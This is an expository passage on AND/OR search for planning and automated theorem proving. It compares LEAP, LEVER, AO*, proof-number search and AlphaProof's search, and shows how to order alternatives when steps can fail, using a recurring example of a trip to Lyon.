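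A direct attempt is more likely to succeed if the model can correct its mistakes. On the basic set of Lean-IMO-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20.0% of the problems when Kung and colleagues gave it 128 separate attempts at each. With one attempt and up to 20 rounds of corrections based on Lean's error messages, it solved 36.6%. LEAP would therefore not need to decompose about a third of these problems. The full program solved 83.3%, so decomposition and the rest of the search still made a large difference on the others.

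In mathematics, trying to solve a goal directly before splitting it does little harm, because a failed proof has no lasting effects. But a failed attempt to book a journey may leave the traveller with a ticket she can't use. When actions are expensive or hard to undo, it makes more sense to split the goal before acting, even if a direct attempt might have worked.

### Provers without LEAP's graph

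LEAP, Numina-Lean-Agent and a system from the company Axiom each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. Numina-Lean-Agent is a general coding agent that works with Lean and has no explicit AND/OR graph like LEAP's. Kung and colleagues don't describe how Axiom's system organises its subgoals.

Solving problems at this level therefore doesn't require an explicit graph like LEAP's. A capable agent may keep track of its lemmas in ordinary files or in its running history. We also can't tell from the results which system is strongest, since all three have a perfect score.

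The graph might still save time. Kung and colleagues report running times that total about 14 hours for LEAP over the 12 problems, about 45 for Axiom's system and about 65 for Numina-Lean-Agent. Numina-Lean-Agent spent more than half of its time on problem A5, and it was faster than LEAP on four of the other problems. The systems also use different models and settings, so the totals don't isolate the effect of the graph.

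Lean-IMO-Bench leaves more room for differences:

| | Basic set | Advanced set |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5, assisted by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro only | 43.3% | 23.3% |

LEAP has a large lead over Numina-Lean-Agent when both use the same model, but Kung and colleagues had to adapt Numina-Lean-Agent to run on Gemini alone. Changing Numina-Lean-Agent's model made more difference than switching from its usual setup to LEAP. The comparison between LEAP and its own tree version is better evidence that the graph helps, because both versions use the same model and otherwise follow the same procedure.

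### What is lost without a checker

Lean can confirm that solving the parts of a decomposition would solve the whole before anyone has worked on those parts. ChatHTN can do something similar by simulating the actions, but its guarantee depends on how accurate its descriptions of those actions are. If the description of driving a truck omits fuel, the planner will accept a trip even when the truck would run out of fuel on the way.

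ADaPT has neither a proof checker nor action descriptions, so it relies on the model to report whether it has succeeded. Prasad and colleagues found that these reports closely matched the actual results in their tests, where the environment described the effect of each action in words. They caution that such reports may be less reliable elsewhere.

Even a fairly reliable judge can be a problem in a large tree. If a model judges each finished subgoal correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge every subgoal in a 20-subgoal plan correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

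Failures also become harder to interpret. If Lean has accepted a decomposition and the proof still isn't finished, the problem must be in the lemmas. But if a travel agent program has marked every subgoal as done and the traveller still isn't in Lyon by noon, the decomposition may have left something out, or a subgoal may not have been achieved, and these faults need different repairs.

A subgoal can also succeed in a way that ruins the rest of the plan. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, by Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, discusses a planner that hands each step of a trip to a language-model agent. The agent might successfully book a flight that conflicts with the schedule. The planner can't check the details of the booking beforehand, because the agent doesn't know which flights exist until it searches, and writing every possible booking into the planner would make the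 planning problem too large. The agent also can't choose well by looking only at its own step, because the right flight depends on what comes next. Daneshi and colleagues therefore give each agent information about the later steps and check the whole plan for conflicts after each booking.

An ordinary program can still do part of the checking. "Have a ticket" is a poor subgoal for an agent because almost any ticket satisfies it. "Have a ticket for a train that leaves from this station today and reaches Lyon before noon" is better because the program can compare each detail with the booking. The program can't establish that the traveller will reach the station in time to board.

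## How to choose which branch to work on next

A goal can have several decompositions that pass every check, and each of them can leave several subgoals open. LEAP follows one branch at a time, so it may use all its allotted computation on a long proof when another branch had a short one. A program can compare branches before finishing them if it can estimate how much work each will take.

### Cost rules

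A *heuristic estimate* is a guess at the cost of solving an open goal, in money, time or any other quantity that adds up. Each link from a goal to one of its decompositions also has a cost. Two rules give the value of the remaining nodes:

- The value of an AND node is the sum of its children's values, because the plan needs all of them.
- The value of an OR node is the value of its cheapest child, including the cost of the link to that child.

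An action has a known cost, and a dead end has an infinite cost. When a child's value changes, the program recomputes the values of the nodes above it, a step called *backup*.

In the Lyon example, suppose each decomposition takes 1 unit of effort, and the estimates are 2 for "Have a ticket", 3 for "Be at the station" and 6 for "Have the use of a car". The train ride and the drive take equal effort, so the comparison omits them. Going by train then takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units and going by car takes 1 + 6 = 7, so the root gets the lower value, 6.

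### The AO* algorithm

AO* uses these values to decide which goal to expand. In the version in *The AO*Algorithm*, it repeats three steps:

1. Start at the root and follow the cheapest plan down, taking the best child at each OR node and all the children at each AND node. Pick one of the open goals at the bottom.
2. Expand that goal by adding its decompositions, with an estimate for each new subgoal. If it has none, give it a cost so high that it counts as unsolvable.
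3. Recompute the values from there up to the root, and mark the cheapest child of each OR node again. Label a node "solved" once everything it needs through its marked child is solved.

The program stops when the root is solved or when its cost passes a fixed limit.

The train plan has the lower estimate, 6 against 7, so AO* works on it first and expands "Have a ticket". If the railway now sells tickets only through its app, the traveller would need an account and a working bank card, each with an estimate of 2. Adding 1 for the link raises the estimate for "Have a ticket" from 2 to 5.

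| | Train | Car | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 6 = 7 | Expand "Have a ticket" |
| After expanding the ticket | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 | 7 | Expand "Have the use of a car" |
| After expanding the car | 9 | 7, solved | Stop |

The neighbour is willing to lend her car. Borrowing it costs 5, plus 1 for the link, so the estimate of 6 was right. The program returns the plan to go by car without expanding "Be at the station".

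AO* doesn't specify which open goal of the lowest-cost plan to expand first. If the program had started with the station and confirmed its estimated cost of 3, the train plan would still have cost 6, against 7 for the alternative. The program would have had to expand the ticket as well before switching. It therefore helps to start with the goal most likely to make the plan worse than its alternatives.

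AO* still needs good estimates. With depth as its estimate, it would have made the same detour as SAINT in Slagle's example, because the one integral left in the tangent branch had depth three, while the cotangent integral had depth two.

Nilsson had proposed a method for AND/OR trees. Martelli and Montanari (1973) extended it to graphs in *Additive AND/OR Graphs* and proved that the resulting algorithm finds an optimal solution whenever a solution exists. Nilsson named the algorithm AO* in a 1980 textbook.

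### When AO* finds the cheapest plan

The guarantee holds only if no estimate is higher than the true cost. In the Lyon example, the train would then cost at least 9, so a finished plan at 7 must be cheaper.

Now suppose the estimate for the car had been 10, although the true cost is 6. The car branch would have started at 11. If the other estimates were right, the program would have finished the train plan at 9 and stopped without finding the plan that costs 7.

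Estimates of zero are always safe, but they don help the program choose between branches. With zeros, AO* would have had to expand "Be at the station" too before it could rule out the train. The best estimates are as high as possible without ever being too high, but nobody can guarantee this for most real tasks.

AO* also requires a graph without cycles. A cycle occurs, for example, when the traveller needs a car to fetch a car. Later algorithms such as LAO* can handle cycles.

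AO* may not be the fastest way to find an optimal plan, even where it is guaranteed to find one. "An Algorithm Better than AO*?" (Bonet and Geffner, 2005) compared it with two other methods on problems such as finding a counterfeit coin and deriving facts from rules. Value iteration recomputes the value of every state until the values stop changing. Learning in Depth-First Search (LDFS) makes repeated depth-first passes and corrects the values along the way. AO* usually beat value iteration when it had informative estimates, but LDFS was almost never slower than either and was often at least ten times faster.

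Bonet and Geffner suggest that AO* loses time by expanding one state at a time and recomputing the best plan after each step. Recomputing takes a few additions, which matters when an expansion takes microseconds but makes little difference when each expansion is a language model call that takes seconds and costs money. These results are therefore a weak argument against AO* for such agents. The tests also used a different rule for AND nodes, taking the maximum of the children's values instead of their sum.

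### Subgoals that several branches share

The sum rule can overestimate the cost of a plan when two branches share a subgoal. Suppose the traveller has to buy a sandwich, a map and an umbrella before she leaves. She can get each from a specialist shop at a cost of 2, or go to a department store and get all three for a total cost of 3.

- Have everything for the trip (AND)
  - Have a sandwich (OR): bakery 2, department store 3
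  - Have a map (OR): bookshop 2, department store 3
  - Have an umbrella (OR): umbrella shop 2, department store 3

The program picks the lower-cost option at each OR node, so it sends her to three shops at a total cost of 6. One trip to the department store would have cost 3, but the program counts that cost once per item, for a total of 9.

Counting the cost of the store only once gives the right total but makes the cheapest plan much harder to find. The best place to buy the map now depends on where she buys the umbrella, so the program can't choose a branch at each OR node separately. With many items and shops, it has to find the cheapest set of shops that together sell everything on the list. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, and an AND/OR graph with shared subgoals can represent any case of it.

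Martelli and Montanari avoid the difficulty by defining the total cost of an additive graph to include a shared subproblem's cost every time the subproblem occurs, even though the program computes that cost only once. Bonet and Geffner object that this total isn't a meaningful cost in problems where the same subproblem keeps recurring.

LEVER compromises by charging each shared subgoal to one owner, the goal whose decomposition introduced it first, and adding no charge to other goals that use it. It adds the charge to all the owner's alternatives, including any that don't need the subgoal, so that it can compare them fairly. The weakness, as Jain and colleagues point out, is that the charge disappears from the root's total if the alternative chosen for the owner doesn't use the subgoal.

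Shared subgoals also complicate backup. If "Be at the station" serves both the train plan and a plan to hire a car there, the planner has to update both plans when that subgoal's value changes. If it updates only one, its cost estimate for the other will be too low.

### Proof-number search

A program may have no cost estimates at all. Proof-number search manages without them by counting leaves. Each node has two numbers:

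- The *proof number* is the smallest number of open leaves the program would have to solve in order to solve the node.
- The *disproof number* is the smallest number it would have to show unsolvable in order to rule the node out.

An open leaf starts with a proof number and a disproof number of 1. A solved node has a proof number of 0 and an infinite disproof number, and an unsolvable node has the reverse.

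| | Proof number | Disproof number |
|---|---|---|
| OR node | Smallest of the children's | Sum of the children's |
| AND node | Sum of the children's | Smallest of the children's |

The program chooses a leaf by moving down the tree from the root. At an OR node, it goes to the child with the lowest proof number, which is the easiest alternative to complete. At an AND node, it goes to the child with the lowest disproof number, which is the part that would be easiest to rule out.

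In the Lyon example, taking the train requires two things and taking the car only one, so this search starts with the car, whereas AO* started with the train. Suppose borrowing the car turns out to have three conditions: the neighbour must be at home, she must not need the car, and her insurance must cover the traveller. The table gives each proof number followed by the disproof number.

| | Train | Car | Root | Next leaf |
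|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | Have the use of a car |
| After expanding the car | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | Have a ticket |
| After finding two ways to get a ticket | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | Be at the station |

At the second step, the ticket and the station have equal disproof numbers, and the program happens to take the ticket first. It finds two ways to get one. It would now have to rule out both to rule out the ticket, so the ticket's disproof number rises to 2 and the program moves to the station. If a strike has closed the station, the train plan fails before the program has explored either way of getting a ticket.

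Proof-number search comes from game playing. A player needs only one winning move but must have an answer to every reply, so the player's turns are OR nodes and the opponent's are AND nodes. *Game-Tree Search Using Proof Numbers*, by Kishimoto, Winands and colleagues, reports that programs have used it to prove that checkers is a draw and to find forced checkmates of more than a thousand moves in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It has also helped plan the synthesis of chemicals.

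The basic version of proof-number search keeps the whole tree in memory. Van den Herik and Winands, in *Proof-Number Search and its Variants*, tested it on 488 winning endgame positions from the board game Lines of Action. It solved 356, while alpha-beta search, the standard method in game programs, solved 383. On 314 positions that all the tested methods solved, however, it examined about 90 million positions, compared with 1.7 billion for alpha-beta. A two-level version that needed less memory solved 470 of the 488.

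Searching depth-first with a threshold also saves memory. Suppose the children of an OR node have proof numbers of 15, 6, 5, 2 and 8. The fourth child remains the best choice until its number exceeds 5, so the program can keep working below it without returning to the root after each step.

Proof-number search suits questions with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a position is a forced win. It treats every open leaf as equally hard, so it may choose one very difficult subgoal over two easy ones. Its disproof numbers also require a complete list of alternatives, which a language model can't supply.

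### Learning the estimates from earlier searches

A program can also learn its estimates. Many theorem provers do this with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeatedly descends the tree and records how often it has visited each branch and how promising that branch looked. It favours promising branches, but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) combines this method with proof numbers.

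*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) adapted Monte Carlo tree search to proofs that split into parts. The program, which is unrelated to HyperTree Planning, uses one model to suggest *tactics*, or proof steps, and another, the critic, to estimate the probability that a goal can be proved. On each pass through the tree, it chooses a tactic for each goal and follows all the resulting subgoals, whereas an ordinary Monte Carlo search follows a single path. Each pass therefore produces a partial proof tree that could become a complete proof.

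The program multiplies the subgoals' probabilities to get the value of their parent. Suppose a theorem splits into two goals. The first splits again into a solved part, with a value of 1, and a part that the critic values at 0.1. If the critic values the second goal at 0.5, the theorem's value is 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. This assumes that solving one subgoal does not change the probability of solving the others.

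With 64 attempts per problem, the program solved 41.0% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in Lean. The best earlier result was 36.6%. An ablation replaced the critic's estimates with a value of 0.5 for every open goal. The success rate fell from 57.4% to 52.2% on a test set of theorems in Metamath, another proof system, and from 78.1% to 65.6% on a set of mathematical identities.

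The quality of the estimates also mattered. Another version trained the critic to score every goal the search hadn't solved as 0. It proved only 63.1% of the identities, which was worse than having no critic. Many of the unsolved goals were provable, so the critic learned to reject useful branches.

### How AlphaProof searches

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the search used by AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover. The search estimates how many tactics a proof still needs. At an AND node, it takes the largest of the subgoals' estimates instead of their sum.

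Under this rule, a split into subgoals of 5 and 5 steps has a value of 5, and a split into 8 and 1 has a value of 8. The program therefore prefers the first split, although the second proof is shorter overall. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the program to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. In the Lyon example, the rule would have kept the train ahead of the car. Even after the ticket's value rises, the train has a value of 1 + 3 = 4, because the ticket and the station now have values of 3 each, while the car still has a value of 7.

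AlphaProof converts the number of steps left, n, into a score of γⁿ⁻¹, where γ is a constant below 1. For example, if γ is 0.9, a goal with 2 steps left scores 0.9 and a goal with 6 steps left scores 0.59. Among alternatives, the search prefers the one with the higher score. Among subgoals that it has to solve together, it uses 1 minus the score, so it prefers the harder one. This is similar to how ABSTRIPS plans for the critical preconditions first.

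The search also has to decide when to look for new tactics, since a model can always suggest more. AlphaProof requests another batch for a goal when

number of times sampled ≤ C × (number of visits)^α

where C and α are constants. If C were 1 and α were ½, for instance, a goal with 100 visits would have about ten batches. The program therefore keeps adding alternatives where the search is most active, without having to list every possible tactic at the start.

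More searching helps, but with diminishing returns. AlphaProof solved 33.2% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with two minutes of computation per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 43.7% with twelve hours, 360 times as much. Training the model further on variants of each problem, at 500 chip-days per problem, raised the share solved to 58.3%. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, and together with a geometry program it reached a silver-medal score.

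These results reflect the training as much as the search. AlphaProof learned from about 80 million formal problems, and its main training run took about 80,000 chip-days. It has since become a component of larger systems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that one of these, AlphaProof Nexus, runs AlphaProof on the subgoals of a proof sketch and has settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

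*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows that a much smaller model can use a similar search. Its 1.7-billion-parameter model, helped by a separate model that finds relevant theorems, solves 79.9% of miniF2F's test problems in 32 attempts. As training went on, the model made fewer search decisions per proof but did more work in each one. A better model may therefore need a smaller tree, though each step takes longer to run.

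The approach has also worked outside mathematics. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (Cosler, Cremers and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Tamarin, a program that checks whether security protocols are safe. Across 16 case studies, the approach found more proofs than Tamarin's standard search, and its proofs were shorter.

### Requesting a new decomposition

AO* assumes that expanding a goal reveals all its decompositions. When a language model expands a goal, it returns one decomposition, and a second request might produce a better one. A goal that already has children can therefore be worth expanding again.

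LEVER allows for this by giving every goal an extra child, which stands for a decomposition that the model hasn't written yet. Its value is an estimate of what it would cost to finish the goal with a fresh decomposition. The search then proceeds much as in AO*:

1. Follow the cheapest plan down from the root. Wherever the extra child is the best option, select that goal for expansion.
2. Have the model write a decomposition, and check it in Lean.
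3. Estimate the cost of each new subgoal, and pass the new values up to the root.

Since the estimates are rough, LEVER requests a replacement only if the estimate for the existing decomposition is at least 1.85 times the estimate for a new one. In the Lyon example, AO* abandoned the train as soon as the estimate for the ticket rose to 5. If the estimate for another way of getting a ticket were still 2, LEVER would look for that other way before abandoning the train, because 5 is more than 1.85 × 2 = 3.7.

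To estimate a cost, a language model reads the goal and picks one of seven price ranges, from under $0.016 to over $0.512. It picks the right range 34% of the time and is within one range 75% of the time. On average its estimates are too low by a factor of about 1.5, but some are too high, so AO*'s guarantee doesn't apply.

LEVER updates its cost estimate for a goal by taking a weighted geometric mean of the original prediction and the costs of the decompositions so far. If the prediction was $0.10, the first decomposition cost $0.40 and the two have equal weight, the new estimate is √(0.10 × 0.40) = $0.20. A failed attempt has no final cost to include, so LEVER raises the estimate by a fixed factor instead.

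On one 1972 Putnam problem, LEVER estimated that a proof would cost $0.72. The first decomposition had three subgoals with a combined estimate of $1.54, above the limit of 1.85 × $0.72 = $1.33. LEVER discarded it without trying any of the subgoals, so nobody knows whether rejecting it saved money. The second decomposition had two subgoals estimated at $0.91, and LEVER proved both. The whole run cost $1.75.

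### How much LEVER saved

Jain and colleagues compared LEVER with an agent from the company NearAI, which works on the whole proof in one long conversation. NearAI's agent was at the top of the leaderboard for PutnamBench, a collection of 672 Putnam problems in Lean. Both systems used the same language model and had a budget of $3 per problem, and an unsolved problem counted as costing the full $3.

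| | NearAI's agent | LEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 80 | 64 (80.0%) | 77 (96.3%) |
| Average cost per problem | $1.44 | $0.95 |
| Tokens read per problem | 42.0 million | 17.9 million |
| Tokens written per problem | 0.36 million | 0.62 million |

LEVER's average cost was 34% lower, nearly all because it failed less often. Each system spent about $67 in total on the problems it solved, but LEVER solved 13 more. The agent's 16 failures added $48, and LEVER's three added $9. These charges mostly reflect actual spending, since 94% of the agent's failures used up the full budget.

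The choice of problems may favour LEVER. Jain and colleagues ranked all 672 by how much NearAI's agent had spent on each in an earlier, published run, and kept those ranked 51st to 150th. They left out the top 50 because some took days, and the rest because they were easy for the agent. They used 20 of the remaining 100, chosen at random, to calibrate LEVER and the other 80 for the test. Every test problem was therefore expensive for the competing agent, and a different agent might have had trouble with other problems. NearAI's agent had also solved all 672 in the published run, so its failures here show only that it was too slow for a $3 budget.

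LEVER's saving also depends on how often each system gets a discount for rereading text. Providers charge much less for text that a model has recently read, in this case $0.007 per million tokens instead of $0.22. In a single long conversation, the model keeps rereading the history, so it gets this discount more often. The main comparison applies the discount to 90% of what each system reads. The agent solved 86.3% of the problems and LEVER solved 96.3%. At the prices they actually paid, the agent averaged $1.07 and LEVER averaged $0.90, a saving of 16%.

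Jain and colleagues attribute the saving to shorter contexts, since LEVER works on each subgoal in its own conversation, without the rest of the proof. At the 90% discount rate, the agent's reading costs about $1.19 per problem and LEVER's about $0.51. LEVER writes more, but that adds only about $0.17. LEVER rarely rejected a decomposition as too expensive, and some replacements saved nothing.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for dividing a proof into separate conversations, but weak evidence for choosing branches by estimated cost. LEVER also uses the estimates to decide when to split a goal, proving it directly if its estimated cost is low. Running LEVER with the same short conversations, but without replacements or cost-based splitting, would measure what the estimates contribute.

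A second experiment gives better evidence that the search can favor a particular kind of proof. Jain and colleagues added a charge for each theorem a proof cites from outside its own subject, such as a theorem about integrals in a proof about the area of a triangle. The search can include any cost that adds up over the tree in this way. On 20 problems, with a charge of $0.10 per citation, LEVER's proofs had 42% fewer of these citations than those of NearAI's agent. Without the charge, they had 1% more. The runs with the charge also had a larger budget and no rule requiring direct proofs of cheap goals, which may explain some of the change.

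Finding a proof first and shortening it later worked better than penalizing length during the search. The penalty made LEVER's proofs 21% shorter than the agent's, at an average cost of $2.59. When the agent rewrote its own finished proofs, they became 31% shorter and cost $1.83, including the original search.

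## How to plan when outcomes are uncertain and actions cannot be listed

An action on the web may not give the same result every time, unlike a step in a proof. A button may do nothing, or a page may be out of date. The possible actions also cannot all be listed, because a search box accepts any text. Lobo and colleagues argue that hierarchical planning is particularly well suited to such tasks. A tree helps a great deal with long plans, but much less with a large number of possible actions at each step. How much it helps with uncertain outcomes depends on why actions fail.

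### How much smaller the search becomes

Suppose an agent has 10 possible actions at each step and needs 12 steps to reach its goal. It has 10¹², or a trillion, sequences to consider. If it knows four subgoals along the way, each three steps from the one before, it has to consider only 10³ sequences for each, or 4,000 in total. If it has three possible decompositions of this size and doesn't know which one works, the total is at most 12,000.

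*Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (Knoblock, 1991) showed that such methods can reduce search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. In the example, three more steps would multiply the number of plain sequences by 1,000 but add only 1,000 to the agent's total.

The calculation assumes that the agent has the right subgoals and that they don't interact. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang analyze interacting subproblems, which the planner has to solve together with a single plan. If two of the four subgoals interact, the agent faces one six-step problem and two three-step problems, for a total of 10⁶ + 2,000 = 1,002,000 sequences. If all four interact, the total is again a trillion.

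A decomposition may also look sound but have no working plan beneath it. If only one in ten works, the agent will go through ten on average, or about 40,000 sequences, which is still very few. The search grows when there are many levels, because a bad outline can have many partly completed versions, and the planner may try them all before abandoning the outline. In tests with ABSTRIPS and a related planner, Bacchus and Yang found that planning from an outline saved work only when the planner could complete most of its outlines. Otherwise it sometimes made planning slower.

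### Subgoals that can be solved in sequence

Splitting a problem into subgoals can still reduce search when the subgoals aren't fully independent. In *Macro-Operators*, Korf (1985) calls a set of subgoals *serialisable* if there is an order in which a program never has to undo one subgoal to achieve the next. Painting the ladder and painting the ceiling are serialisable because the painter can paint the ceiling first.

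Whether subgoals are serialisable can depend on how they are worded. Korf points out that the difficulty in stacking blocks comes from the choice of subgoals rather than the blocks themselves. In the Sussman anomaly, adding the subgoal "C on the table" and building the tower from the bottom up immediately gives the three-move plan.

Subgoals are harder to use for Rubik's Cube. The obvious subgoals are to get each small piece into its place, but all the published solutions Korf knew of move pieces that are already in place. Searching without subgoals is impractical because the full-sized cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, and a computer trying a million twists a second would need 700,000 years on average.

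Counting finished subgoals doesn't help either. Korf tested this measure and three others on a smaller cube with 3,674,160 arrangements, where he could compute the true distance to the solution. The average distance was 8.76 moves overall and close to that for almost every score. The arrangements that scored as nearly finished were farther from the solution than average. An agent that measures its progress by counting finished subgoals could be misled in the same way.

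Korf's remedy is the *macro-operator*, a stored sequence of moves that temporarily undoes earlier subgoals but restores them by the end and achieves one more. The program can then solve the subgoals in order, applying one macro for each. The number of macros it has to store is the sum of the numbers needed for each subgoal, while the number of possible arrangements is the product of those numbers.

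The goals still have to be put in a good order. Koehler and Hoffmann (2000), in *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, proved that deciding whether one goal must come before another is PSPACE-hard, which in general makes it as hard as planning itself. They therefore use quicker tests that find only some of the useful orders. Hoffmann built a planner that used this technique to solve problems with 50 blocks, but the technique made another planner much slower on the Tower of Hanoi.

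Solving subgoals in order can also make a planner miss a plan that exists. Koehler and Hoffmann's method is guaranteed to find an existing plan only if no sequence of actions leads to a dead end. A traveller with €110 who buys a non-refundable €80 ticket has achieved "Have a ticket", but can no longer achieve "Have a room". Web agents can face similar dead ends when they pay for something or send a message.

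### Actions that nobody can list

Subgoals shorten the sequences an agent has to search, but they don't reduce the number of actions at each step. With 100 actions per step instead of 10, the four subgoals would require searching 4 million sequences. With an unlimited number of actions, the agent couldn't list all the options for even the first step.

When actions cannot be listed, an agent needs another way to narrow the choice. MEDAKA has the model derive the volume to pour, and most language-model agents have the model propose one action or a few. A flat agent, which keeps a single running history instead of a tree, can do this too, so the ability to act without a full list of actions comes from the model, not the tree.

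The tree is more useful for comparing strategies. The short descriptions "Go by train" and "Go by car" cover a vast number of action sequences. If the traveller can't get a car, a planner can reject every drive to Lyon without considering any routes.

With this convenience, the planner loses its guarantee of finding a plan. A systematic search through a complete list of actions will find a plan if one exists, given enough time, but a planner that relies on proposals will find one only if the right strategy is proposed. Suppose each request to a language model has a 20% chance of producing a strategy that works. If the requests are independent, the chance that ten in a row fail is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). If the model has no chance of producing the right strategy, more requests won't help, so redrawing decompositions, as LEVER does, can make failure less likely but can't rule it out.

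### Predicting a state along the way

A language model can also propose a situation for the plan to pass through, and leave the actions to an ordinary planner. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Inspire or Predict?*, tested this on planning problems with complete descriptions of the actions. Their program works as follows:

1. Put the goals in order, and look for conflicts with the starting position. In a problem like the Sussman anomaly, this step moves C off A before the program works on the tower.
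2. Give the goals one at a time to Fast Downward, a widely used planner.
3. If Fast Downward runs out of time on a goal, ask the model for a few facts that should hold partway there. Plan to reach that state, and try the goal again from it. Do this at most ten times per goal.

With 10 possible actions per step, a good halfway state replaces one 12-step search through 10¹² sequences with two 6-step searches through 10⁶ sequences each. The final plan is always valid because Fast Downward finds and checks every action in it.

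Yu and colleagues also tried a version in which the model picks the next action from a list instead of predicting a state. The table shows how many problems were solved within three minutes, not counting time spent on model calls.

| | Blocks (50) | Logistics (42) | Depot (22) | Mystery (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward alone | 26 | 17 | 5 | 15 |
| GPT-5 alone | 50 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Ordered goals, no model | 40 | 42 | 15 | 15 |
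| Ordered goals, model picks actions | 37 | 42 | 17 | 15 |
| Ordered goals, model predicts states | 49 | 42 | 19 | 15 |

Ordering the goals raised the number of problems solved from 63 to 112, and adding predicted states raised it to 125, so most of the gain didn't require a language model. Part of the gain may not require decomposition either, because Yu and colleagues ran Fast Downward with settings that look for the shortest plan, which is harder than finding any plan. Solving goals one at a time doesn't guarantee the shortest overall plan, so a fairer comparison would run Fast Downward with settings that accept any plan.

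The version that picks actions solved three fewer Blocks problems than the version with no model. This is odd, since the program uses the model only where the planner has already failed. Small differences in running time near the three-minute limit could have caused the gap.

Mystery is a delivery problem in which random words replace all the names. The renaming does not affect Fast Downward, but GPT-5 solved none of the problems, and predicted states did not help. The model's proposals seem to depend on knowing what trucks and crates normally do. Yu and colleagues suspect that in Depot, where trucks carry crates that have to be stacked, the planner sometimes undid a goal it had already achieved while trying to reach a predicted state.

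### Plans whose steps can fail

So far, every action has had a known result. Now suppose a plan has three steps, each of which independently succeeds with probability 0.8. The probability that all three succeed is 0.8³, or about 51%.

If the plan fails, the agent could start again from the beginning. Two independent attempts both fail with probability 0.488², so at least one succeeds about 76% of the time. But if the agent has a second way to do each step, also with an 80% chance of success, a step fails only when both ways fail. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and the whole plan succeeds about 88% of the time.

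Putting OR nodes inside a plan also takes slightly less work than having a single choice at the top. The agent attempts an average of 3.5 steps, against 3.6 if it restarts the whole plan, because it doesn't repeat the steps that have already worked.

The figures assume that the second way is as likely to work after the first has failed as it was before, which is often untrue. A fault in the railway's booking system would stop the app, the ticket machine and the counter. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of a fault that blocks every way of doing it for the whole day, and that otherwise each way fails independently one time in nine. A single way still works 80% of the time (0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8), but a fallback helps much less.

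| | Independent failures | Half of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| One retry of the whole plan | 76% | 66% | 51% |
| An alternative at each step | 88% | 70% | 51% |

If two ways of doing a step share half of their failures, the second works only 44% of the time after the first fails, instead of 80%. This reduces the advantage of alternatives over a retry from 12 points to 4.

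A weaker fallback that fails for different reasons can therefore be better than a stronger one that shares the first method's faults. If the weaker fallback works only 60% of the time but its failures are unrelated to the first method's, the step succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%, compared with 89% for the stronger one. Shared faults are a risk when a language model writes the alternatives, because if the model has misread the task, all of them may contain the same mistake, such as searching for the wrong product.

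### Which alternative to try first

The order in which the agent tries alternatives changes the average time it takes but not its chance of success, as long as a failed attempt doesn't spoil the others. Suppose the railway's app takes 1 minute and gets the traveller a ticket 30% of the time, while the counter takes 4 minutes and works 80% of the time.

- App first: 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8 minutes on average
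- Counter first: 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 minutes on average

The rule is to divide each alternative's probability of success by the minutes it takes, and to try the alternative with the highest result first. Here the app scores 0.3 per minute and the counter 0.2, so the app comes first. Lobo and colleagues' web agent ranks alternatives only by likelihood of success, so it would start with the counter.

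Greiner, Hayward and Molloy (2002), in *Optimal Depth-First Strategies for And-Or Trees*, credit this rule to a 1975 paper by Herbert Simon and Joseph Kadane. Comparing two alternatives shows why it works. If A and B have success probabilities p and q and costs c and d, trying A first costs c + (1 − p)d on average, and trying B first costs d + (1 − q)c. The first total is lower exactly when pd > qc, or equivalently when p/c > q/d. In a longer list, swapping two neighbours that are out of order always lowers the average cost, so the best list is in order throughout.

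At an AND node, the agent should start with the part that has the highest probability of *failure* per unit of effort, since one failure ends the branch. Suppose the traveller needs both a seat on the train and a hotel room. Checking for a seat takes 1 minute and fails 30% of the time. Finding a room takes 10 minutes and fails 40% of the time. Starting with the seat takes 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 minutes on average, and starting with the room takes 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 10.6 minutes.

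Sometimes an alternative is worth trying mainly because it gives access to others. In Simon and Kadane's example, someone digs for treasure at several sites, one layer at a time. Geiger and Barnett, in *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*, work through a case with eight layers at three sites. One of the top layers has the lowest ratio of probability to cost, with a 10% chance of treasure at a cost of 10. The best plan still starts there, because a layer just below it has an 80% chance at a cost of 1. Likewise, a web page that probably doesn't contain the answer may be worth opening for its links.

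### Applying the rule to a whole tree

A program can apply both rules from the bottom of an AND/OR tree upward, replacing each finished subtree with a single test that has a combined probability and cost. Greiner and colleagues illustrate this with a baby who likes a food if it is sweet, or if it contains milk and either fruit or cereal. Each test costs 1. A food has a 30% chance of being sweet, an 80% chance of containing milk, a 20% chance of containing fruit and a 70% chance of containing cereal.

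1. Between fruit and cereal, test cereal first. The pair has a 76% chance of success and an average cost of 1.3.
2. Test milk before that pair, because milk has the higher probability of failure per unit of cost (0.2 against 0.18). The three together have a 60.8% chance and cost 2.04.
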